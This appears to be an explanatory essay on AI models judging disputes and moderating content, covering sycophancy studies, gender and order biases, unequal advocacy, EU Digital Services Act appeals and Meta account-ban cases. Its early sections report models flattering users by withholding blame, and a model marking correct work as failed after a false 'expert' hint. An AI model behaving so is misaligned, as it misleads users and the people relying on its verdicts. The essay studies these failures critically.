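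This is the best evidence that the narrator effect, at least in this form, has almost disappeared from leading models. It can easily return, though. Instructions to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Having the model reach its verdict and then soften the wording avoided nearly all of the increase. A company that wants a friendly refund bot should probably do the same.

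A model can get a neutral score by treating both versions alike and still be misled by both, because the third-person version also comes from the poster's one-sided account. The sample sizes in the study of tone suggest that this matters. The study used only posts where the model agreed with the top comment that the poster was wrong. Of 1,892 usable posts, that left 949 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 869 for Claude Sonnet 5, 975 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 350 for Llama 4 Scout. The three newer models therefore seem to have blamed the poster in only about half of the posts.

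That is close to the 51 percent that Cheng and colleagues found for older models in their Science study. Because the newer models were about equally lenient when the story was told in the third person, the cause is probably the story itself, or a standard of blame that differs from Reddit's. Reddit's standard isn't obviously right, since participants in the experiment disagreed 27 percent of the time even when the top comment and a model both found the poster at fault.

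For *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 unaltered Reddit posts in two ways. They first asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions", as if the narrator were a stranger, and then sent the same post as a user's message with no instruction. Of the judgments in the first reply that the narrator was wrong, 27.7 percent were missing from the second for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40.6 percent for GPT-5 and 46.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Changes in the other direction were much rarer.

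The models in this study are older than the three that did well in the deference test, but the designs also measure different things. In the study by Li and colleagues, both versions of the story are in the first person, so grammatical person can't be the cause. The versions differ in whether the narrator is also the user and whether anyone has asked for an evaluation. If a user confesses without asking for a verdict, and the model offers sympathy and no verdict, that counts as withdrawing its criticism. This resembles the collapse in blame that *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found when it removed the instructions. To separate the two causes, researchers could attach the same request for a verdict to both versions.

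When a background note said that the user had been feeling lonely, the models withheld a further 12.9 percent of their critical judgments on average, compared with 10.3 percent for distress and 7.8 percent for joy. Since even joy had an effect, part of the increase comes from mentioning any emotion. People in the middle of a quarrel are often distressed, and chatbots that remember earlier conversations may already have such notes.

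Researchers usually test models through the developers' programming interface, which may behave differently from the app on a user's phone. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two using posts from ELEPHANT and found that they differed in social sycophancy. Scores from the programming interface may therefore not reflect what the buyer would see.

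### What the verdict does to the quarrel

The Science study by Cheng and colleagues also tested what such replies do to people. It consists of three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from Reddit, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a model set up to do one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an endorsing reply, on scales from 1 to 7:

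| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant actions such as apologising, taking the first step or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, participants' willingness to repair was about 10 percent lower after endorsement than after criticism. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 percent of the letters written after a critical reply and 50 percent of those written after an endorsing one. The letters are more convincing evidence than the ratings because writing an apology is closer to making one, though nobody had to send the letter.

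The experiments compared only endorsing and critical replies, because the researchers found that readers often took neutral ones as approval. The gap could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the experiments can't show how endorsement compares with not consulting a chatbot. Some participants in the live chat had presumably been in the right, and for them a lower willingness to apologise isn't clearly a harm.

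A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that the damage comes from the endorsement rather than the friendly wording, which fits the argument for receptiveness. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect of the endorsement, although they trusted the reply less than when they believed a person had written it.

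The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The researchers suggest this is one way endorsement might discourage repair, but they examined it only in an exploratory analysis. A private user could partly correct for this by asking the model for the strongest honest account the other party could give. Some of that account would be guesswork, but the buyer would at least have to think about how the lamp looked when the seller packed it.

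Users have little reason to choose a tougher chatbot. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the model that gave them. Many also called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair". If the buyer and the seller have each discussed their dispute with such a model, both may bring it to the marketplace believing that a neutral judge has already decided in their favour.

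## Whether both sides get equal treatment

If the seller loses the lamp dispute, they may suspect that the marketplace's model favours buyers, or women, or people who write well. Nobody can confirm this from one verdict, which may look reasonable. To check, the marketplace would have to run a swap test on many cases, then count how often the verdict changes and who benefits.

### Flip rate and directional gap

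Suppose the marketplace takes 100 old disputes, each between a man and a woman, and its reviewers agree that the buyer should win 50 of them and the seller the other 50. The model decides each dispute twice, once with the woman as the buyer and once with the man as the buyer, with the rest of the text unchanged.

| Version | Deserving buyers who win | Undeserving buyers who win | Correct verdicts |
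|---|---|---|---|
| Woman buys, man sells | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
| Man buys, woman sells | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80 of 100 |

Buyers win 60 cases when they are women and 40 when they are men. A check of overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, because the model is right 80 percent of the time in both versions.

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the exchanged feature changes. The directional gap measures how much more often those changes help one side than the other. If w cases flip in favour of women and m cases flip in favour of men, out of N cases:

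flip rate = (w + m) / N

directional gap = (w − m) / N

Suppose that, out of 100 disputes, the woman wins both versions of 24 and the man wins both versions of 4. In the other 72, the same side, buyer or seller, wins both versions regardless of gender. The flip rate is then 28 percent, and the directional gap is 20 percentage points.

A marketplace needs both the flip rate and the directional gap, because a model can favour neither side and still decide disputes badly. A model that tossed a coin would have a directional gap near zero but would flip about half of the cases. The marketplace should also rerun some cases unchanged, because part of any flip rate is ordinary inconsistency.

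*The Silent Judge* (2025) tests models that grade other models' answers, using a measure close to the flip rate. It also counts how often the written explanation names the exchanged feature as a reason for the verdict. If a model never mentions that feature, a losing party can't detect the bias by reading the explanation.

### Gender and blame

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, ran a swap test on 11,270 conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole. They kept posts with exactly one other party, a stated gender for both people, and at least 70 percent agreement among voters about whether the poster was at fault. GPT-4o then produced versions with all four combinations of male and female for the poster and the other party. Four models judged the poster: GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,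 a reasoning model built on Qwen.

Changing one person's gender changed between 5.2 percent (Llama) and 19.1 percent (Qwen) of verdicts, and 64 to 73 percent of the flips favoured women. A flip favours women if the model clears the poster only when the poster is a woman, or blames the poster only when the counter-party is a woman. The table separates the two, with directional gaps in percentage points:

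| Model | Poster's gender: flip rate | Poster's gender: gap | Counter-party's gender: flip rate | Counter-party's gender: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distill | 6.2% | 0.9 | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4% | 1.6 | 12.0% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.4% | 1.0 | 6.0% | 3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 17.6% | 1.1 | 20.5% | 9.4 |

When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts, GPT-5 mini's verdict differed from its majority verdict in 7 to 10 percent of runs, so inconsistency may account for much of its flip rate. But inconsistency alone can't explain the directional gap. The selection rule also removed the closest conflicts, where verdicts would probably flip most easily.

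In the study, a female counter-party multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. These odds apply to an individual post in a statistical model, and most posts are far from the point where the verdict would change. GPT-5 mini had the highest figure, 9.2, but the share of male posters it blamed rose only from 14 percent when the counter-party was a man to 23 percent when she was a woman. For a dispute between a man and a woman, exchanging both genders is more useful. GPT-5 mini blamed 23 percent of men in conflict with a woman and 13 percent of women in conflict with a man. For Qwen, the figures were 30 and 20 percent.

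Sharma and colleagues argue that this is more than leniency toward women. Leniency toward the person being judged would explain why the models blamed female posters slightly less often, but not why the counter-party's gender mattered more, since nobody had asked the models to judge the counter-party. In one conflict, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and the debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

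That argument depends partly on what counts as leniency. In a follow-up, the models rated counter-parties on scales from 1 to 10, and gave women about half a point more sympathy and 0.3 to 0.6 points less responsibility for the conflict. If a model assigns less responsibility to the counter-party, more of the blame falls on the poster. Leniency toward women on either side of a dispute would fit the results fairly well, and a man in a dispute with a woman is worse off under either description.

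The biased verdict can also be the right one by Reddit's standard. When the counter-party was changed from a man to a woman, Llama switched to blaming the poster in 870 posts, and Reddit had blamed the poster in 44 percent of them. In that 44 percent, Llama's mistake was excusing the same behaviour toward a man.

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In each of its 1,298 scenarios, the narrator has clearly done something wrong and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has diverted the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Gemini 3 Pro assessed whether each model's reply put all the blame on the narrator.

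In conflicts between couples, the test swapped both people's genders, and the models fully blamed male narrators 23 percentage points more often than female narrators on average. GPT-5.4 fully blamed male narrators in 90.2 percent of cases and female narrators in 67.9 percent. In public conflicts, such as one colleague taking credit for another's work, the test changed only the narrator's gender, and the average gap was 6 points.

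This fits the earlier result, in which the poster's own gender had a small effect and the other person's gender a larger one. It doesn't fully confirm that result, because the two sets of scenarios also differ in subject, and quarrels between couples may bring out the bias for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues found that the other person's gender had a stronger effect in relationship conflicts, but the effect remained in all four models when they excluded romantic conflicts and reran the analysis on 6,855 posts.

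The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable across the two studies, because a reply can divide the blame and still find the narrator at fault, so a gap in full blame may be much larger than a gap in verdicts. Gemini could also have inferred the narrator's gender from phrases such as "your girlfriend" and applied a bias of its own. To check, Si and colleagues had people compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrators' genders, and Gemini's judgments of full blame matched the majority's 78 percent of the time.

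### Could the rewriting cause the result?

GPT-4o changed slightly more than gender when it rewrote the Reddit posts. In the published example, it also corrected small mistakes in the poster's English. It was instructed to move a pregnancy to another character when a gender swap made the original impossible. Moving the pregnancy can change who was exhausted and who was unsympathetic.

An audit found that 4 of 50 rewrites failed to express the poster's intended gender, while all 50 expressed the counter-party's. Those four failures would slightly weaken the measured effect of the poster's gender, but they can't explain why the counter-party effect was several times larger. Paid annotators found 97 percent of a sample internally consistent.

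A better control would have GPT-4o lightly rewrite the posts without changing anyone's gender, to see how many verdicts change anyway. Sharma and colleagues don't report one. The nearest substitute is *Harsher on Male?*, whose scenarios had no genders until software inserted words such as "boyfriend" and "girlfriend" in the final step. No model retold the story between versions, and the bias still went in the same direction. The rewriting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the bias, though it may have affected its size.

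People have gender biases too. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, analysed 126,716 comments on the same forum. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, and 5.4 points more likely if the other party was also of the opposite gender. About 81 percent of these comments came from women, so the crowd's verdicts may favour women. But a marketplace that uses one model applies the same bias to every case, whereas people in a crowd have different biases.

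A simple precaution in refund disputes is to replace names and pronouns with "buyer" and "seller" before the model reads the file. The size of the problem in these disputes is unknown, because only 15 of the 11,270 Reddit conflicts concerned shopping.

### Order and length

The best evidence on whether the order of the parties affects the outcome comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which tested 20 model set-ups on two-party disputes that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the model's choice of winner in 11 percent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.1, 16 to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58 percent for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

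GPT-5-nano showed little directional bias, choosing the first party 51 percent of the time. Mistral Small 3.2 flipped less often, in 35 percent of trials, but chose the second party about 65 percent of the time. Gemini's 11 percent may not reflect order at all, because it also departed from its usual verdict in 8 to 11 percent of runs when it decided the same cases without any arguments.

Stronger models are also more consistent when they grade other models' answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answers changed 32 percent of verdicts by the very small Qwen3-1.7B and 12 to 15 percent of verdicts by MiniMax models. Grading answers is a different task from judging disputes, but the figures for the stronger models are close to those from the legal disputes.

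The number of arguments had no consistent effect across models in the legal disputes. Gemini 3 Pro sided with the party that made more arguments 43 to 45 percent of the time, while Qwen3-8B did so 57 to 59 percent of the time. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could adjust the number of arguments to suit it, but most people wouldn't know to find out which model it was.

Padding seems to influence stronger models less, at least when they grade other models' answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured the bias from adding a harmless stock phrase, which was 55 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13 percent for MiniMax. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), the rate of length bias was 11 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 percent for o4-mini.

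A long submission can also hurt the person who wrote it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested models on online debates and found that, with a simple prompt, they did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones. If a buyer sends four rambling pages about the lamp, the model may misunderstand the main point.

### Polish, dialect and a second language

Good writing has a large effect on automated graders. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared 550 pairs of human and AI-written essays that made the same main argument about a public controversy. The grader rated the AI's essay higher on argument quality in 96 percent of debates. When given only the main arguments, it rated the AI's higher in 63 percent, so most of the AI's advantage came from the rest of the essay. The graders also rated common arguments higher than rare ones, which could harm a party with an unusual but valid point.

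These were essays, with no money at stake. In the legal disputes, two law graduates compared pairs of arguments written by four models. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, but neither ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, whereas the judge models consistently rated them the least persuasive. The judge models were evidently responding to something that these two readers didn't value. It may have been polish, though the experiment doesn't show what it was. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges.

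Dialect is a more serious problem, because people can't easily change how they write and shouldn't have to. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gave ten models the same content in different varieties of English. The models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models favored continuing a text in standard English even when the text was in African American English. Because the first study was about housing and the second about language itself, neither shows that a buyer who writes in dialect loses more refund claims. But a model that associates a dialect with bad character could easily apply that bias when judging whether the buyer or the seller is lying.

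A marketplace that puts both parties' submissions in one prompt reduces the advantage of the last word but may worsen dialect bias, an effect reported in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). One model could restate both accounts in the same plain style before another compares them. The parties should confirm the restatements, since a model that "corrects" a dialect may also change the meaning.

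Moderation can fail in a related way, by penalising the people a rule protects. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the filter on the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod uses machine learning but is not an LLM judge. At its strictest setting, it flagged only 22 percent of hateful messages but blocked up to 89.5 percent of harmless ones that used sensitive words to teach or support a group. It relied heavily on slurs to detect hate, so in a quarrel, a filter like this could block a reply that quotes a slur to object to it.

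There is less evidence about second languages. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nan Li, Bo Kang and Tijl De Bie, which found that models' verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole posts changed when the posts were translated. But translated posts are usually fluent, and no published experiment seems to have tested the harder case of a dispute between a seller who writes in halting English and a fluent buyer. Researchers could easily do so by rewriting one party's messages in old cases as a learner of English might write them, and counting how often the verdict changes.

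### When the judge already has an opinion

A judge may also rate an argument more highly because it supports a conclusion the judge already accepts. People do this. There is surprisingly little direct evidence that language models do too, although it would be natural to expect it.

Models can take a side on an issue before they are given any arguments. In *MillStone* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B favoured the US military's use of drone strikes, while Grok 3 mini strongly opposed it. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position, but stopped once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

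*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* is the closest 2026 test of whether such opinions distort how a model judges arguments. It gave models arguments that earlier research had classed as strong or weak, some for a policy and some against it. Most of the models didn't reliably recognise the stronger ones. Their poor judgment could come from prior beliefs or from not being very good at the task.

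In the legal disputes, the models first decided each case from the facts alone and then received a good argument for the other side. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7 to 11 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 to 18 percent, and Qwen3-32B in 81 to 93 percent. Appeal judges had split on these cases, so a model that almost never changes its verdict may have settled on it before considering the other side's argument, rather than being independent. Claude changed its verdict much more often, in 55 to 66 percent of trials, when the prompt included its own first answer and the argument came as a user's reply.

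Someone else's opinion can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a software task in which a model received a false assessment from an "expert" before checking the work. The model confirmed that all 200 database rows had moved correctly but still marked the job as failed. If a marketplace shows the model an employee's first impression of the lamp dispute, the model could easily repeat that impression as its verdict.

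Hearing both sides helps people with strong beliefs judge claims more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after two GPT-4o debaters argued opposite sides. It slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent when a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was the correct side about half the time.

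This may not carry over to AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main result in its title, but its prompts assigned some judges a belief and told them to take it into account. Those judges may have failed to correct their judgments partly because they were following instructions.

In a direct test, researchers would record a model's own view of many disputes, then have it grade arguments for both sides that blinded human readers had found equally strong. If it consistently gave higher marks to the arguments that matched its own view, that would be good evidence of bias.

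### A company against a person writing alone

If the lamp's seller is a large retailer with lawyers and its own AI, and the buyer types a complaint on a phone, the retailer will probably submit the better argument. In the legal disputes, the stronger of two AI advocates (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o) won between 63 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases can't explain the stronger advocate's advantage.

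| Judge model | Wins for the stronger advocate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90–91% |

Some of this effect is proper, because a better advocate may raise a point that deserves to win. These were also close cases, where arguments should matter most. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show that good advocacy sways models more than it sways people. Choosing a judge that advocates can't sway wouldn't necessarily help the buyer, either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by the quality of the advocate, but its decision changed in 58 percent of trials when the parties switched places.

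A company has other advantages that better writing can't remove. It keeps shipping records, it can learn from thousands of earlier verdicts, and it can pay for an expert's opinion. *The Silent Judge* found that models preferred an answer labelled as an expert's to one labelled as an ordinary person's, although in that study too the models were grading answers rather than deciding disputes.

The opposing argument is that a cheap automated decider helps the weaker side most. A buyer with a 200-dollar claim can't sensibly hire a lawyer, and if the alternative is a court hearing, many buyers will drop the claim and the retailer will win without having to respond. With a model, the buyer can submit a badly organised complaint at midnight, be prompted for the missing photograph and get an explanation of what the rule requires. The buyer can also use AI to write the complaint, which narrows a gap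 that used to require a paid lawyer to close.

This argument is plausible, and for very small claims it may well matter more. But no published experiment seems to compare how unrepresented people fare before a model and before a human decision-maker. Such a study would also have to count people who would otherwise never have filed, because the argument is about them. There is much stronger evidence that unequal advocacy changes verdicts, though it comes from AI advocates in 15 appeals and not from real buyers.

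One result suggests that giving the disadvantaged side a summary of lawyers' arguments could reduce the inequality. In the legal study, GPT-4o argued against itself, and only one copy received a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. That copy won 56 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When GPT-5.1 argued against itself, the range was lower, at 51 to 59 percent. Most of the differences were too small to be significant individually, but the copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons.

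A marketplace could do something similar by sending both parties the same short list of issues before they write. The retailer would learn little from it, but the buyer might learn that the case depends on how the seller packed the lamp, and photograph the box before throwing it away.

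## What an appeal can correct, and what it reveals

Suppose the buyer of the chipped lamp repeats "lying crook" in a public review of the seller, and the marketplace's model removes the review and suspends the buyer's account. On appeal, someone looks at the decision again and can correct it, for example if the marketplace's rules call for a warning after a first insult. Appeals can also expose a faulty rule. If fifty buyers a week win appeals over the word "crook", the cause is probably one sentence in the model's prompt rather than fifty separate mistakes. An appeal may also be the buyer's only hearing, because the buyer had no chance to respond before the model made its decision.

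A marketplace can serve one of these purposes and neglect the others. If its employees restore every account whose owner complains but never tell the people who maintain the prompt about the complaints, the model will suspend more buyers next week for using the same word.

### What makes a second look independent

A second review helps only if it is prone to different errors from the first. If the model wrongly suspends 100 users and all of them appeal, a reviewer who errs in 10 percent of cases, independently of the model, would leave about 10 of them suspended. If the marketplace instead sends the same files to the same model with the same prompt, nearly all 100 may stay suspended, because whatever caused the first error is still there.

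Rerunning the same model would lift a few wrongful suspensions by chance, since models sometimes change their answers in close cases, but it would also lift some deserved ones. A different model would probably do better, though perhaps not by much if it is given the same unclear policy sentence.

A second human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform's second reviewers share its policy, training and tools. They cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its draft opinions to an internal quality review. The extra review had no appreciable effect on how often an appeal court later sent cases back.

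The buyer can sometimes do more than the marketplace to make an appeal independent of the first decision, by supplying information that decision lacked. This might be an earlier message in which the seller admitted to packing the lamp badly, or evidence that someone else had taken over the account. The buyer can't supply this information through an appeal button with no space for an explanation.

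### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union regulates platforms' appeals through the *Digital Services Act* (2022) of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union. The adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, treats automation differently at each stage:

| Article | What the platform must do | Rule on automation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Tell people who report illegal content what it decided | Disclose its use |
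| 17 | Give reasons to users whose content or accounts it restricts | Disclose its use |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months | Staff must supervise, and automated means can't be the sole basis |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified outside body | None for the outside body |

Under Article 17, the platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the content breaks that rule and how the user can challenge the decision. It must do so by the date the restriction begins. The duty covers suspended accounts as well as removed posts, but not deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

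The model can therefore remove the buyer's review without any human involvement, as long as the marketplace discloses this. If the buyer then complains, the platform may not decide the complaint "solely on the basis of automated means", and "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decision. The Act doesn't specify how long they must spend on a complaint or what they must read, so a quick click to approve the model's rejection might satisfy the wording.

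Article 20 gives both sides of a content dispute a right to complain. The buyer can complain if the marketplace removes the review, and the seller can complain if the marketplace leaves it up after the seller reports it as illegal. The seller's right is less clear when the report alleges only a breach of the marketplace's own rules, because the Act's notice procedure concerns illegal content. However, at least one certified body accepts such disputes.

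Article 20 gives each side a right to complain, but it doesn't require the marketplace to ask the seller for a response before granting the buyer's complaint. It covers only decisions about content, accounts and the ability to earn money from content, so it wouldn't help the buyer recover the 200 dollars for the lamp. Small platforms are mostly exempt.

Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body can't impose a binding settlement, and the user can still go to court.

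This arrangement makes it cheap to complain, but because users choose the body, one that often sides with them could attract more cases and more fees. The Act tries to limit this incentive by requiring the bodies to be impartial and forbidding them to link their members' pay to outcomes.

### How often platforms lose

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the closed cases.

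The caseload has grown since then. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when this one body received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, and it had made 10,285 decisions by the end of the period. Where it could review the content, the results were:

| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
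| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

The other 7,378 were default decisions, in which the centre ruled for the user without reviewing the merits because the platform hadn't sent the content. If these counted as ordinary wins, users would have won 88 percent of the time. The 59 percent figure is much better evidence about moderation, since a default shows only that the platform didn't cooperate.

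Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms sometimes claim they can't locate the offending post, or send the text of the user's profile instead. A suspended user may therefore win without anyone outside the platform learning what the user did.

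The platform can also ignore the ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the body's recommendation almost 90 percent of the time. At Meta's platforms the figure was about 13 percent, and fewer than 7 percent of complainants got what they had asked for. User Rights has an interest in showing that platforms should comply more often, but that doesn't explain the large gap between TikTok and Meta.

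Outside bodies can still be useful before they rule. User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their own decisions at this stage in 35.8 percent of completed cases, although one did so in more than half of its cases and another in only about 2 percent. The platforms' policies hadn't changed, so the explanation, or the prospect of an outside ruling, probably prompted the corrections.

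It is also fair to ask whether the bodies are independent of the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. Meta set up the Oversight Board, so the centre is indirectly connected to Meta. Its results don't suggest that it favours the company, though. It overturned 71 percent of the decisions to leave content up on Instagram, a higher share than for any other platform.

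### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

People don't choose at random which decisions to appeal, so the 59 percent is not proof that platforms get most decisions wrong.

About half of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed were decisions to leave up alleged hate speech. Three campaigning organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, partly to document patterns of hate speech that platforms miss. The centre sided with them 68 percent of the time. This is good evidence that platforms miss a lot of hate speech, especially in smaller languages, but weak evidence about ordinary removals. On bullying and harassment, the category closest to the lamp quarrel, the centre overturned only 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave content up.

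Even a body that never made a mistake couldn't work out the error rate from its own cases. Here are two invented platforms whose reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 19,600 | 18,000 |
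| Appeals that succeed | 34% | 36% |

The overturn rates are almost the same, but Platform B makes five times as many mistakes. Half of the wronged users appeal on Platform A and only a tenth on Platform B, perhaps because B hides the appeal button or because its users have stopped expecting an answer. The Commission's 30 percent figure could come from platforms like either one.

The overturn rate usually exceeds the error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But it could be lower if the reviewers repeat the model's mistakes and reject many valid appeals. The platform will then look more accurate than it is.

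Patterns within the appeals are often more useful than the total. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 percent of removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, compared with 45 percent of removals for hate speech. A platform with such a gap should check whether its rule on restricted goods is unclear or its model applies the rule too broadly. The centre doesn't do this itself, because its decisions don't include general observations about policy.

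### Account bans at Meta

In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts she used to run an English-teaching business with her husband. The accounts had nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the case from a New York Times investigation. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never said which post was the problem.

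Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, had her accounts hacked and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. Any reviewer who considered who had been controlling the accounts could have seen the problem. Running the posts through the same system again would only have confirmed that they broke the rules.

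A similar complaint came from Toronto in September. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, reports that Jasmine Ault lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and could reach only AI chatbots. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post that draws on Canadian news reports, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never named the rule she had broken.

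More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The group behind it also offers account-recovery services, according to 凤凰网科技, so it may benefit from the publicity. We can't tell from the petition or the press cases how common wrongful bans are, because journalists pick clear and upsetting examples. But Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board. Many of those are presumably fake, with no owner who would complain. Still, if Meta were wrong about only one account in 10,000, a billion bans would include 100,000 mistakes.

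Meta denies that AI has made enforcement worse. Its spokesman told the Times that the new tools make fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about appeals. Whichever tool banned Rodney's accounts, Meta should have noticed the hacking during the appeal process.

Meta says that people make the final decision on these appeals. That is hard to reconcile with a refusal that arrives within minutes, though an employee could have clicked "reject" that quickly. A user can't tell whether a person made the decision. Meta could settle much of the argument by stating in each refusal whether a person read the appeal and what that person looked at.

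European users have stronger formal rights. The Hansons live in Portugal, where Article 17 entitles them to a specific reason and Article 20 to a decision that isn't solely automated. Article 12 also requires platforms to offer a means of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. If Meta offered EU users only a chatbot, it would seem to break that rule. Ault, in Canada, can't use any of these provisions.

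There is a reasonable case for a cautious appeal process, because a system that readily returns accounts will sometimes give them to thieves. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. But this risk doesn't justify leaving owners with no way to reach a person, since theft is one of the situations in which they most need one.

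### The Oversight Board's account cases

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, its first review of a permanent account ban. The case concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board found that Meta was right to ban the account, but criticised how Meta handles such cases, on behalf of both the journalist and the banned user.

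Meta hadn't promptly reviewed either threat after the user posted it. It acted after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then needed two rounds of review to find the threats. The Board wrote that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. The delay also hurt the account holder, who might have changed course after an earlier, clearer penalty.

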